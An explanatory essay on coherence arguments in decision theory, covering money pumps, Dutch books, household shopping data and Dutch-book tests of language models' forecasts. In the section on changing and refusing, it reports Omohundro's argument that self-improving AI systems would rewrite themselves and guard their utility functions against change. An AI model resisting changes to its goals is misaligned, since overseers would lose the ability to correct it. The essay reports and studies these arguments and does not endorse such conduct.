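# What inconsistency costs an agent, and what it would lose by adopting a single goal

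## What is an inconsistent agent choosing between?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. The agent may be a person, a company, an animal or a computer program, as long as it has preferences, meaning that it ranks some outcomes above others and chooses accordingly. Real agents seldom do this consistently. The same person may refuse to pay $10 to save an hour on Monday and pay $50 to save an hour on Tuesday, even though nothing about the two days is different. An agent like that wastes some of what it has. It could end the waste by changing what it wants, but then it might stop pursuing things it now cares about. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which loss is larger.

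### Preferences, utility and four axioms

The standard picture of a consistent agent comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set it out in the 1940s. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. An expected utility maximizer looks at each available action, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total:

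EU(action) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a tutorial from an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example in which an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A coin toss that gives an orange on heads and three plums on tails is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so the agent should trade an apple for it. The unit is arbitrary, because doubling every number would leave every choice the same.

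Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among gambles fit some utility function exactly when they obey four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. An indifferent person would then prefer the egg, so this person has a gap in their preferences, which completeness forbids.

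*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An ordinary coffee drinker can easily violate this, as in an example from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

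*Continuity* rules out any outcome so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. For example, most people would rather go out for a free lunch than stay at home, and would much rather stay at home than break a leg. They still go out for the lunch, even though there is a small risk of breaking a leg on the walk.

*Independence* requires that improving one branch of a gamble, without changing the rest, improves the gamble. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives the example of a coin toss between two holidays. If one of the holidays now comes with some travel money, anyone who likes having travel money should prefer the new coin toss to the old one.

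An agent is coherent when its preferences fit one utility function in this way and its beliefs fit one probability distribution, and incoherent otherwise.

### The pizza and the penny

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent. It doesn't show that incoherent preferences harm an agent. The usual argument for that is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain.

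Arbital's version involves a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom. The waiter offers to replace it with pineapple for one penny, and the diner pays, since the preference is presumably worth at least that much. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. The diner's preferences have not changed, so the waiter can repeat the same offers, and after a hundred rounds the diner will have lost a dollar.

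Decision theorists call the diner's strategy dominated, because keeping the first slice would have been better in one respect and worse in none. In Gustafsson's higher-stakes version, a university dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three successive swaps among three job contracts, and the professor ends up with the first contract again, $60 poorer.

A diner who enjoys the swapping has bought some entertainment for a penny and lost nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any behavior fits some utility function, because one can always write down a function that ranks that exact history above every other. Calling an agent incoherent is therefore a meaningful criticism only once we have settled which differences between outcomes matter to it, and most diners don't care how many times the plate changed hands.

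The equivalent of a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. For someone who puts the chance of heads at 60% and the chance of tails at 70%, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and 70 cents is a fair price for one that pays a dollar on tails. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.30, pay out one dollar however the coin lands, and keep 30 cents.

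Few people would make that mistake, but others are harder to spot. Suppose a football fan thinks there is a 60% chance of rain, a 70% chance that the match is cancelled if it rains, and a 20% chance of both rain and cancellation. Each figure sounds reasonable alone, but the first two imply that the last should be 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. At Arbital's prices, a bookmaker sells the fan ten tickets that each pay $1 if it rains and ten that each pay $1 if the match is cancelled given rain (refunded if it stays dry), and buys ten that each pay $1 if both happen. The bookmaker makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the match goes ahead.

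No real agent can check every belief against every other in this way. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) describes a method that allows for this limit, called logical induction, for reasoning about unproved mathematical statements. The agent sets prices on the statements as if they were stocks. The prices can still contain some mistakes, but they must not let any trader with limited computing time and limited risk make unlimited profit by trading against them.

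### Staying, repairing and consolidating

The diner could stay as they are and put up with the loss. If no waiter ever offers the swaps, the diner may lose nothing.

Or the diner could repair the inconsistency, which means removing it while keeping several values. There are six strict rankings of three toppings, and adopting any of them ends the pump. A diner who ranks mushroom first, pineapple second and onion third still likes all three, and still cares about friends and sleep. Katja Grace, the AI Impacts page's primary author, expects repaired agents to end up much as they began, but less conflicted. Her example is a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It will more likely settle on twelve than develop a sudden wish to ride a dolphin. Repair takes time and thought, so a sensible agent will stop before removing every inconsistency.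 Its residual incoherence is the inconsistency that remains after it has made every repair worth the effort.

The drastic course is consolidation, in which the agent replaces its several values with a single goal and optimizes that. The diner would decide that mushroom pizza is all that matters and put every dollar and waking hour into it. The waiter's swaps would no longer work, but friends and sleep would matter only so far as they led to more mushroom pizza.

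An agent can repair its inconsistencies without consolidating its goals into one, because the four axioms don't limit how many things a utility function can contain. Repair and consolidation are easy to confuse because after either one, the agent can be described as maximizing a utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) reconstructs the old case for coherence starting from whatever things the agent happens to care about. Arbital states explicitly that "utility" is not a separate good to pursue in place of everything else.

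Arbital's example of a hospital administrator makes the same point with money. The administrator can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. An administrator who cares equally about every life, but buys the transplant and turns down the machine, could save more people by moving the money, without adopting new values. An administrator who gives a ten-year-old five times the weight of a seventy-year-old can also be coherent, as long as the weight stays the same from one decision to the next.

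An agent doesn't need a single goal to be coherent. Repairing its inconsistencies and consolidating its values into one goal can both stop the waste, but consolidation also discards its other values. An agent considering consolidation should therefore compare it with repair, and count in its favor only the waste that repair would leave.

### An argument for changing and an argument for refusing

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that agents will change. He argued that self-improving AI systems would tend to behave like rational economic agents, whatever goals they started with. He reasoned that a system able to rewrite its own software has a strong incentive to do so, because an improvement made today benefits it for the whole of its future. Such a system will look for its own weaknesses, including incoherent preferences.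 In the talk that presented the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro counted a system as exploited if it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values".

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources even without a swindler. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who wastes time and fuel driving in circles. Markets and natural selection create pressure to remove such irrationalities, but only those that a competitor is already exploiting. A system that inspects its own design can consider every weakness it might have. Omohundro holds that it will remove them all if doing so doesn't take too many resources, and that this process approaches an expected utility maximizer in the limit.

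*There are no coherence theorems* objects that Omohundro ignored completeness, so even a successful argument against cycles would not yield a utility maximizer. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh identify another unstated premise, that the gains from being less exploitable outweigh the disadvantages of becoming a maximizer, including the possible loss of values. They point out that this depends on how likely anyone is to exploit the agent.

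Omohundro goes on to argue in the talk that systems will protect their utility functions, because a change of goals would look disastrous by their current goals. An agent that loves books, for example, would take care not to become one that burns them. If he is right, a machine that values both chess and checkers has reason to set a rate of exchange between them, but no reason to give up checkers. His argument therefore supports making an agent's goals consistent but counts against replacing them with a single goal, at least for an agent that can see what it would be giving up.

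In *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, DragonGod (2023), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, asks whether you would take a pill that made you an expected utility maximizer, and answers "I most emphatically would not." This maximizer would have one fixed utility function over states of the world, and its goals would never change. DragonGod argues that human values are instead influences on decisions, shaped by past rewards, that grow stronger or weaker with the context. They are also complicated, and leaving out a small part may ruin the whole. DragonGod concludes that reducing them to one fixed function would destroy most of what a person now values, so the person, judging by those values, should refuse the pill. One commenter replied that competition may produce such optimizers anyway, even if they are a bad idea.

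The pill is a good test because it separates wanting fewer inconsistencies from wanting to be a different kind of agent. A commenter on DragonGod's earlier post, *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), suggested that agents will tend to resolve the inconsistencies they notice, at least among things they care about a lot, without needing or wanting to become maximizers in every respect. DragonGod largely agreed. In the later discussion, DragonGod also turned down a pill that would add only a little coherence, but was willing to take pills that edited particular values.

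Omohundro and DragonGod agree more than they seem to, since both judge the change by its effect on what the agent already wants. They disagree about where repairing inconsistencies leads. If an agent's values can fit into one rich, stable function, thorough repair turns it into a maximizer with little loss. But if its values shift with context, repair eventually starts to remove things the agent would have liked to keep.

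### What the losses are worth

An inconsistent agent is comparing the value of the future if it stays as it is with the value of the future if it adopts a single goal. It must judge both by the values it has before any change. If it used the values it would have afterward, adopting a single goal would be too easy to justify. For example, a diner who had come to care only about mushroom pizza would fully approve of the decision to change.

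Suppose an agent has resources R to spend in some period and loses a share L of them, its leak rate, to its own inconsistency. If it stays as it is, it has (1 − L)R to spread over everything it values. If it repairs itself, it still spreads its resources over everything it values, but it has R minus what the repairs use and what it loses to a smaller leak. If it consolidates, it has at most R, all of which goes to one goal. With a leak rate of 1%, consolidation recovers at most 1% of the agent's resources, and the agent stops spending anything on its other values.

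Grace has raised the puzzle that it is hard to put any value on the leak. An agent might be indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It starts with two apples, swaps each for $1, and spends the $2 on one apple. It regarded every swap as even, so it must be indifferent between two apples and one. Economists draw indifference curves through the bundles of goods that an agent ranks equally. This agent has two sets of curves that cross, and by moving along one and then the other it can get from any bundle to any other. The inconsistency also spreads to the values of other goods, so that a loaf of bread worth $2 is worth both one apple and two.

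When an inconsistent agent loses a dollar, some of its preferences count that as a loss, but a chain of its other preferences implies that it has lost nothing. Similarly, the pizza diner lost a penny through a series of swaps, each of which the diner considered an improvement. It is not clear why the diner should reform because of the lost penny instead of concluding from the swaps that losing pennies is fine. Grace observes that such an agent seems to have as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent. She is not sure that the confusion must always spread to everything, and she notes that slightly inconsistent people do not seem indifferent between all things.

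We can count an inconsistent agent's losses in resources that are useful for all of its values, such as money, time and energy. Grace's agent sometimes values an apple at one dollar and sometimes at two, so its holdings are worth its cash plus either one or two dollars per apple. If it loses a dollar and keeps its apples, the total falls by a dollar at either price, so it is worse off by both sets of preferences.

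The same test works without prices. In another of Arbital's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples regardless of how much an orange is worth to her.

Counting lost resources works better for the losses from inconsistency than for the losses from adopting a single goal, which leaves the agent's resources intact but removes most of what they were for. To put both in the same unit, we can ask what share of its resources the agent, judging by its present values, would give up each period to keep the values it would otherwise lose. An agent with crossing indifference curves may have a range of answers instead of one. But if even the lowest is well above the share of resources it loses to inconsistency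 each period, the agent can reject the single goal without first settling the exact trade-offs between its values.

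## How much can an adversary extract from inconsistent choices?

Money-pump arguments concern the resources an inconsistent agent can lose to other people. Economists have searched ordinary shopping records for money pumps to estimate how large these losses could be.

### Measuring a pump from receipts

We can infer some of a shopper's preferences from receipts, even though we can't observe them directly. A shopper who buys one basket of food when a second would have cost less presumably prefers the first, since they could have bought the second and saved the difference. If the same shopper later buys the second basket when the first would have cost less, no stable utility function on which more food is better can account for both purchases.

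Suppose a shopper buys apples and bread in two weeks with different prices:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | $9 | $6 |

A trader who knew this in advance could start with four apples and a loaf, sell them to the shopper for $9 in the first week, and buy one apple and four loaves on the market for $6. In the second week, the trader could sell that basket to the shopper for $9 and buy four apples and a loaf for $6. The trader would end up with the original stock and a profit of $6 from the $18 the shopper spent.

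The economists Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turned this into a measure of how serious an inconsistency is. Their money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of the shopper's spending:

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices in the two weeks, x₁ and x₂ are the baskets the shopper bought, and p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The example gives (3 + 3) / 18, or 33%. For a longer loop, in which the shopper's purchases rank A above B, B above C and C above A, the index is the trader's total gain over all the steps divided by the total cost of the baskets.

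The trader is imaginary, and Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether anyone would run such a scheme. But the index also has a meaning without a trader, because a shopper like this one could have saved the $6 by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order, as Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) point out in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*.

### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. They sorted each household's food purchases by brand and grouped them into 26 four-week periods, which made 325 pairs of periods to compare. In 395 of the households, or 80%, at least one pair conflicted. Checking loops of three and four periods revealed conflicts in only one more household. The index averaged about 6%, which they estimated as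 $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Only a handful of households had a typical index above 10%.

A trader could take much less than 6% of a typical family's food budget, because the index is an average over the pairs of periods that conflict. The median household had only two such pairs out of 325. A trader who exploited both would collect about 6% of two months' spending each time, or about $50 in all. The average household spent about $5,500 on food over the 26 periods, so its leak rate from this source would be roughly 1%. The trader would also have needed to know in advance which periods to target.

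The true figure may be lower, because some of the conflicts may come from errors in the price data. The economists used shelf prices, but about one purchase in seven was made at a different price, mostly because of coupons. They tested whether price errors of that size could explain the conflicts, and could not rule this out for any of them. The test is designed to favor that explanation. Still, they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of their measured size before the test rejected it for even 5% of the conflicts.

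However, the stores changed prices for ordinary reasons, not to exploit anyone's inconsistencies, and the changes happened to expose some conflicts. An adversary who chose the prices could look for bigger conflicts and repeat any trade that worked. The 1% estimate therefore applies to a trader who does not set the prices.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar figures from more recent data on the meat and vegetable purchases of 1,055 supermarket customers in China over 24 months. The records of 84.5% of the customers contained conflicts, and the average index was 5.6%, compared with 12.5% for simulated customers who split the same budgets at random. The smallest cost of breaking every loop in a customer's record averaged 0.4% of what the customer spent on the two foods, which fits with a leak rate of 1% or less.

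In the American data, by contrast, random choice rarely produced conflicts. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their money at random among all the brands, only three or four in 494 had any conflict, far fewer than the real families. Random behavior can come very close to satisfying the axioms, so the absence of conflicts doesn't show that someone is choosing well.

The same data provide a rough test of whether people are easier to exploit when their values change with circumstances. If a shopper follows one utility function in summer and another in winter, even small price changes can expose them to a money pump, and the pump grows as the two functions diverge. Echenique and colleagues expected ice cream purchases to show larger pumps between summer and winter than between winter and spring, which are both cold. The index was 1.5% between summer and winter and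 2.2% between winter and spring. Seasonal tastes did not seem to expose the households to bigger losses, but stores often lower prices when demand peaks, which could hide the effect.

### Finding the most profitable pump

A record of 26 purchases contains about 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops, so the American study stopped at loops of four. In a comment published under the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proved that the mean and median index are both computationally hard to find, meaning that the running time of every known method grows explosively as the record gets longer. They proposed using the largest and smallest single pumps instead, which a computer can find quickly.

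This difficulty would not protect a shopper, because a trader does not need to know the average. Lanier and colleagues showed that a trader can find the most profitable set of trades by solving a linear program, which computers do easily even when the problem is large. The average can also mislead. In one of their examples, a shopper's purchases contain four loops, worth $2, $1, $2 and $1 to a trader, for an average of $1.50. A small change to one purchase removes both $1 loops, which makes the shopper more consistent but raises the average to $2. The most a trader could take is $2 in either case. The value of the largest loop can understate what a trader could take, because several smaller loops may be worth more together. In another of their examples, the largest loop is worth $5, but a trader could make $8 by running two $4 loops side by side.

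Some pumps don't depend on inconsistency. Lanier and colleagues describe a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when they cost $1, and two units of each when they cost $2. A trader can make money by stocking up at the low price. But if these are festive goods, the consumer wants more of them during the holidays, when they are expensive. The index of Echenique and colleagues excludes such cases because it counts only loops in which the trader never loses money on a step.

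### Has anyone become a money pump?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched for evidence that inconsistency harms people in practice. Of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and intransitive preferences, none described anyone repeatedly exploiting a real person through a cycle of three or more options.

They found a little more on *preference reversals*, in which someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. Their example is a person who prefers lottery ticket A, which has a high chance of winning, to ticket B, which has a larger prize, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. The person ends up with no ticket and $2 less.

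Of 1,036 articles found in this search, only four reported experiments in which people lost something through their preference reversals, and in all four the losses soon shrank. In Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of exploitation, and was below 5% after nine. In Chu and Chu (1990), one group's reversals dropped from 55 to 1 after three trades. In Cherry and Shogren (2007), only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds. Participants in Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) kept reversing as often as before, but the average reversal cost them 39% less.

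When there is no trader, people learn less reliably. Reversals became rarer over repeated rounds in several market experiments, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds played for real money. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found that market experience got rid of the usual reversal and made the opposite one more common. An adversary who takes money openly seems to teach the victim to stop, so to keep a pump going, the adversary would have to make each loss too small or too well hidden to notice.

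To find examples their searches had missed, Arkes and colleagues asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had left people poorer, sicker or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and thought one worth a closer look, an experiment in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rules of probability. They acknowledge that the lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that incoherence is harmless. Many researchers may have considered the harm too obvious to test, and others may have looked for it, found nothing and not published their results.

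Two further studies they describe suggest that coherence may do people little good. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer asked 125 academics, almost all economists, for several probabilities about a prostate cancer screening test. They checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule, and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

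The other study, by Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011), gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. This counts against the idea that inconsistent people always end up poorer, but it doesn't show whether they got more of what they wanted. Someone who steadily prefers $10 today to $12 next month is coherent, yet will leave the experiment with less money than someone who waits.

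### Do consistent people end up richer?

The best evidence on the other side comes from a large experiment in the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured how consistent participants' choices were and compared the results with their wealth. Each participant divided tokens between a blue and a red account over 25 rounds, with exchange rates that changed each round. This produces the same sort of record as a series of shopping trips, so the same axioms apply. Participants averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent.

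A person whose score was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011) reported in the working-paper version that this estimate accounted for current income, education and family structure. It hardly changed when they also accounted for past income, risk tolerance and results from a standard personality test.

If inconsistency caused the wealth gap, it would be expensive. The gap is much larger than a leak rate of 1%, but that doesn't rule out a connection. If a household that saves 10% of its income stopped losing another 1% and saved that too, it would save 10% more every year. Over time, even a small loss could make a noticeable difference in wealth.

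But the experiment didn't make anyone more or less consistent, so something else could cause both the high scores and the wealth. Cognitive ability is an obvious candidate, since Chen and colleagues found that it affects consistency in experiments like this one. Controlling for education and past income removes some of its influence, though probably not all.

Chen and colleagues also provide a more direct test. Their 1,055 supermarket customers took part in a similar experiment, dividing tokens between two accounts over 22 rounds. If the experiment measured a general tendency to make costly mistakes, the people who did badly in it should also have had more conflicts in their grocery records. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.01, and it stayed close to zero on three other measures of consistency. Better food buying therefore probably doesn't explain why the more consistent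 Dutch households were wealthier.

Better decisions about saving and investment could still explain the link between consistency and wealth, since those decisions look more like the token task than grocery shopping does. The supermarket scores are also noisy. Chen and colleagues compared each person's choices with random rearrangements of them, and could tell 77% of the participants apart from random choosers in the experiment but only 23% in the supermarket. The same customers' grocery scores from different years had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.19. Scores this unstable are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else, so the Chinese results weaken the case for a causal link without disproving it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to make some people more consistent in an experiment and then track their wealth for years. Even a causal link would not show that anyone had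 exploited the less consistent households, since those households might have lost the money through their own waste.

### What a pump needs

An adversary who wants to pump an agent has to know its preferences, want to exploit them, control the goods it cares about, and be able to repeat the trade. The waiter in the pizza example can do all of this only because the diner has announced a circular preference and has nowhere else to eat. (Language models are more exposed in one respect, because anyone can learn a model's preferences by asking it thousands of questions.)

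The economist David Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, shows that the cost of a mistake depends heavily on who controls the goods. Suppose you think that eating an apple will save your life, and you would pay $10 million for one. Your mistake costs you nothing, because you pay the same market price as everyone else. But if you think that only apples from one particular farm will save you, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge you up to $10 million.

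The expected loss from pumps in a given period is roughly:

expected loss = q × m × n

where q is the chance that a capable adversary turns up, m is what the adversary takes per round, and n is the number of rounds before the agent catches on. When the dean in Gustafsson's example sells the professor a full circle of job contracts, m is $60. If one dean in fifty were willing to try this, and the professor saw through it after one round, the expected loss would be $1.20. Money-pump arguments establish that m is greater than zero, but most of the evidence from experiments is about n, and hardly anyone has measured q.

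If q is zero, the agent loses nothing to pumps, however absurd the trades it would accept. An agent should spend effort on repairs that prevent likely losses, and a ruinous series of offers isn't likely just because a philosopher can describe it.

Removing an inconsistency also gives an agent only limited protection, because most real-world exploitation doesn't rely on inconsistency. Exploitative employers use economic power or threats, fraudsters lie, professional investors make money from people who know less about the stock market, and powerful countries threaten weaker ones with military force. All of these methods work on a victim whose preferences satisfy every axiom. A coherent victim can also be disastrously wrong. Arkes and colleagues point out that someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 1%, and the chance that it doesn't at 99%, has perfectly coherent beliefs.

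An adversary who can no longer money-pump an agent may switch to another method, such as lying. If the pump would have brought in $60 and a well-chosen lie would bring in $50, making the agent's preferences consistent saves the agent only $10. The saving is larger when lying is risky or the adversary has no other method.

Some organizations succeed despite having the kind of cyclic preferences that, according to money-pump arguments, make an agent exploitable. Suppose three directors of a company are choosing among sites X, Y and Z for a factory. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but the majority prefers X to Y (Alice and Bob), Y to Z (Bob and Carol), and Z to X (Carol and Alice). A consultant who could keep calling new votes and charge a fee for each change of plan could lead the board through this cycle repeatedly.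 Democracies can do something similar over a longer period, as one government reverses the decisions of the last.

Yet many company boards decide by majority vote in competitive industries, and democracies have survived among hostile rivals. Either voting cycles do them little harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. This is only modest evidence that cycles are harmless, because a board's competitors usually have boards too, so we rarely see how it would do against a fully coherent rival.

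In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members of a group discount the future at different rates, every method of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time, unless it lets one member dictate or sometimes passes up an option that everyone would prefer.

Suppose one member of a pair values a dollar next year at 90 cents and the other values it at 50 cents, and each additional year of delay multiplies the value by the same factor again. If their valuations count equally, the pair values a dollar in one year at 70 cents and a dollar in two years at 53 cents. Offered $72 in one year or $100 in two, they plan to take the $100, because it is worth $53 to them now and the $72 is worth only about $50. After a year, the choice is between $72 immediately and $100 a year later. They now value the $100 at $70, so they take the $72.

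In laboratory experiments by Jackson and Yariv, fewer than 2% of the people who made such decisions on behalf of a group were consistent over time. The surest way for a group to avoid this inconsistency is therefore to let one member dictate its decisions, but few groups would think consistency worth that.

### When competition protects inconsistent traders

Individuals also change their minds over time, and a trader could try to profit from this. But Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive market, no consumer goes through a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with. The result holds even if consumers have very strange preferences about the future and are completely wrong about how they will behave later.

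Laibson works through a case with three days of consumption. A character called Naif has 3 units of goods for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Naif always gives the present extra weight. On the first day, Naif's utility is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts consumed on each day. Naif plans to treat the second and third days equally. But when the second day comes, Naif's utility is ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so the second day has become twice as important as the third. Naif doesn't see this coming.

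Suppose first that Naif can trade with only one person at a time, who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. On the first day a trader offers to replace (3, 2, 1) with (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). Naif likes the smoother plan just enough to accept, and the trader keeps the difference. On the second day a trader offers to replace the remaining (1.46, 1.46) with (1.84, 0.92). Naif, who now wants more today, accepts again. Naif ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less on every day than the original (3, 2, 1). The traders take about a third of a unit out of six, or 5.6%.

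When many traders compete, they offer better terms until none makes a profit, and a unit of goods on one day trades for a unit on any other. Naif first trades (3, 2, 1) for (3, 1.5, 1.5). On the second day Naif changes the plan and trades back to (3, 2, 1). Naif loses nothing, because both trades are at the same price. Similarly, if several waiters competed to swap the pizza diner's toppings, the fee would fall from a penny to zero, and the diner could keep cycling through the toppings without losing money.

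Self-knowledge also protects against exploitation. A trader with no competitors can't take anything from someone who has Naif's preferences but correctly predicts the change of mind. That person realizes on the first day that they would undo any smoother plan on the second, so they won't pay for one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. One is that trading is free. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when each trade has a cost, a consumer may lose money by trading back and forth, but only if the consumer is wrong about their own future behavior. Another is that preferences are time-separable, meaning that how much a person enjoys one day's consumption doesn't depend on what they consumed on other days. Habits and addictions violate this assumption.

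Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give an alternative condition that protects some people with changing tastes from being impoverished through the market. These people consume the same amounts whether or not they foresee the change, and a single unchanging utility function would have produced the same consumption. The protection holds even if their preferences are not time-separable.

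A person can also end up worse off under competition without losing any resources. Laibson's example starts with a plan to consume (2.5, 2, 1.5) over three days. At competitive prices, a person with the same preferences as Naif will again end up with (3, 2, 1). The total is still six units, so counting lost resources would show no harm. But by the first day's preferences, the change is about as bad as losing 1% of all consumption. The new plan is also worse by the second day's preferences, since there is less to look forward to, and on the third day the person has a third less to consume.

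Competition doesn't end hidden fees either. Laibson priced a printer that cost $29.99, including its first cartridges, and would use $2,400 worth of ink over four years at 500 pages a month. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006) explained why an honest competitor often fails to win these customers over. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and careless customers each pay $90 in fees that they didn't expect. If half the customers are careless, competition pushes the advertised price down to $55. Careless customers then pay $145 in total, while careful ones pay $55 and take some trouble to avoid the fees. If a new bank offers an account with no hidden fees for $100 and warns everyone about the fees elsewhere, customers who listen will do better to stay with their current bank and avoid its fees.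 The banks make no profit, because the extra money from careless customers subsidizes the careful ones.

A perfectly coherent person can overlook a fee, so paying a hidden one doesn't show incoherence. But auctions on eBay suggest that ignorance only partly explains why separate shipping charges raise sellers' revenue. In 80 auctions run by Hossain and Morgan, items with free shipping brought in an average of $7.54, while items with a $3.99 shipping charge brought in $10.14 including the charge. In a later set of 76 iPod auctions, Brown, Hossain and Morgan displayed the charge at the top of some of the pages. Consistent bidders who saw it there should have lowered their bids by a dollar for every dollar of shipping, leaving the seller's revenue unchanged. Instead, each extra dollar of shipping raised revenue by 66 cents, compared with $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout.

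## How exploitable are today's AI systems, and does capability reduce it?

Inconsistency is much easier to study in language models than in people. Economists needed two years of receipts to estimate how inconsistent a family's grocery shopping was. With a language model, a researcher can ask each question in a separate session, so that no answer influences the next, and then search the answers for contradictions that someone could exploit for money.

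### Betting against a model's forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of stock market events and treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. They then calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by trading those tickets with the model.

Their worked example concerns a stock's move on the next day, measured against its typical daily swing. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one typical swing, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to a move in either range. The last figure should equal the sum of the other two, 0.7833. The bookmaker therefore buys a third of a ticket on the fall and a third of a ticket on the rise for a total of 26.1 cents, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 27.2 cents. If the move is within the combined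 range, the bookmaker collects 33.3 cents and pays out 33.3 cents, and if it is outside, all the tickets are worthless. The bookmaker keeps 1.1 cents in both cases, or about 0.011 per unit staked.

With many events, a computer can find the best set of bets by solving a linear program:

guaranteed profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the number of tickets the bookmaker buys on it, negative if the bookmaker sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the bookmaker's profit in the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the maximum is the largest such profit that any allowed set of bets can guarantee. The total stake is limited because a bookmaker with a sure profit could otherwise double it by doubling every bet. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in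 the 1930s that this guaranteed profit is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent with one another.

The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. In the example, raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.011 each and lowering the largest by 0.011 would remove the contradiction, and no smaller changes would.

Andrews and Sarkar ran this test on 15 models and 100 stock-date pairs. They gave each model the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided the next day's possible moves into four ranges, and asked about all 14 combinations of ranges that were neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user.

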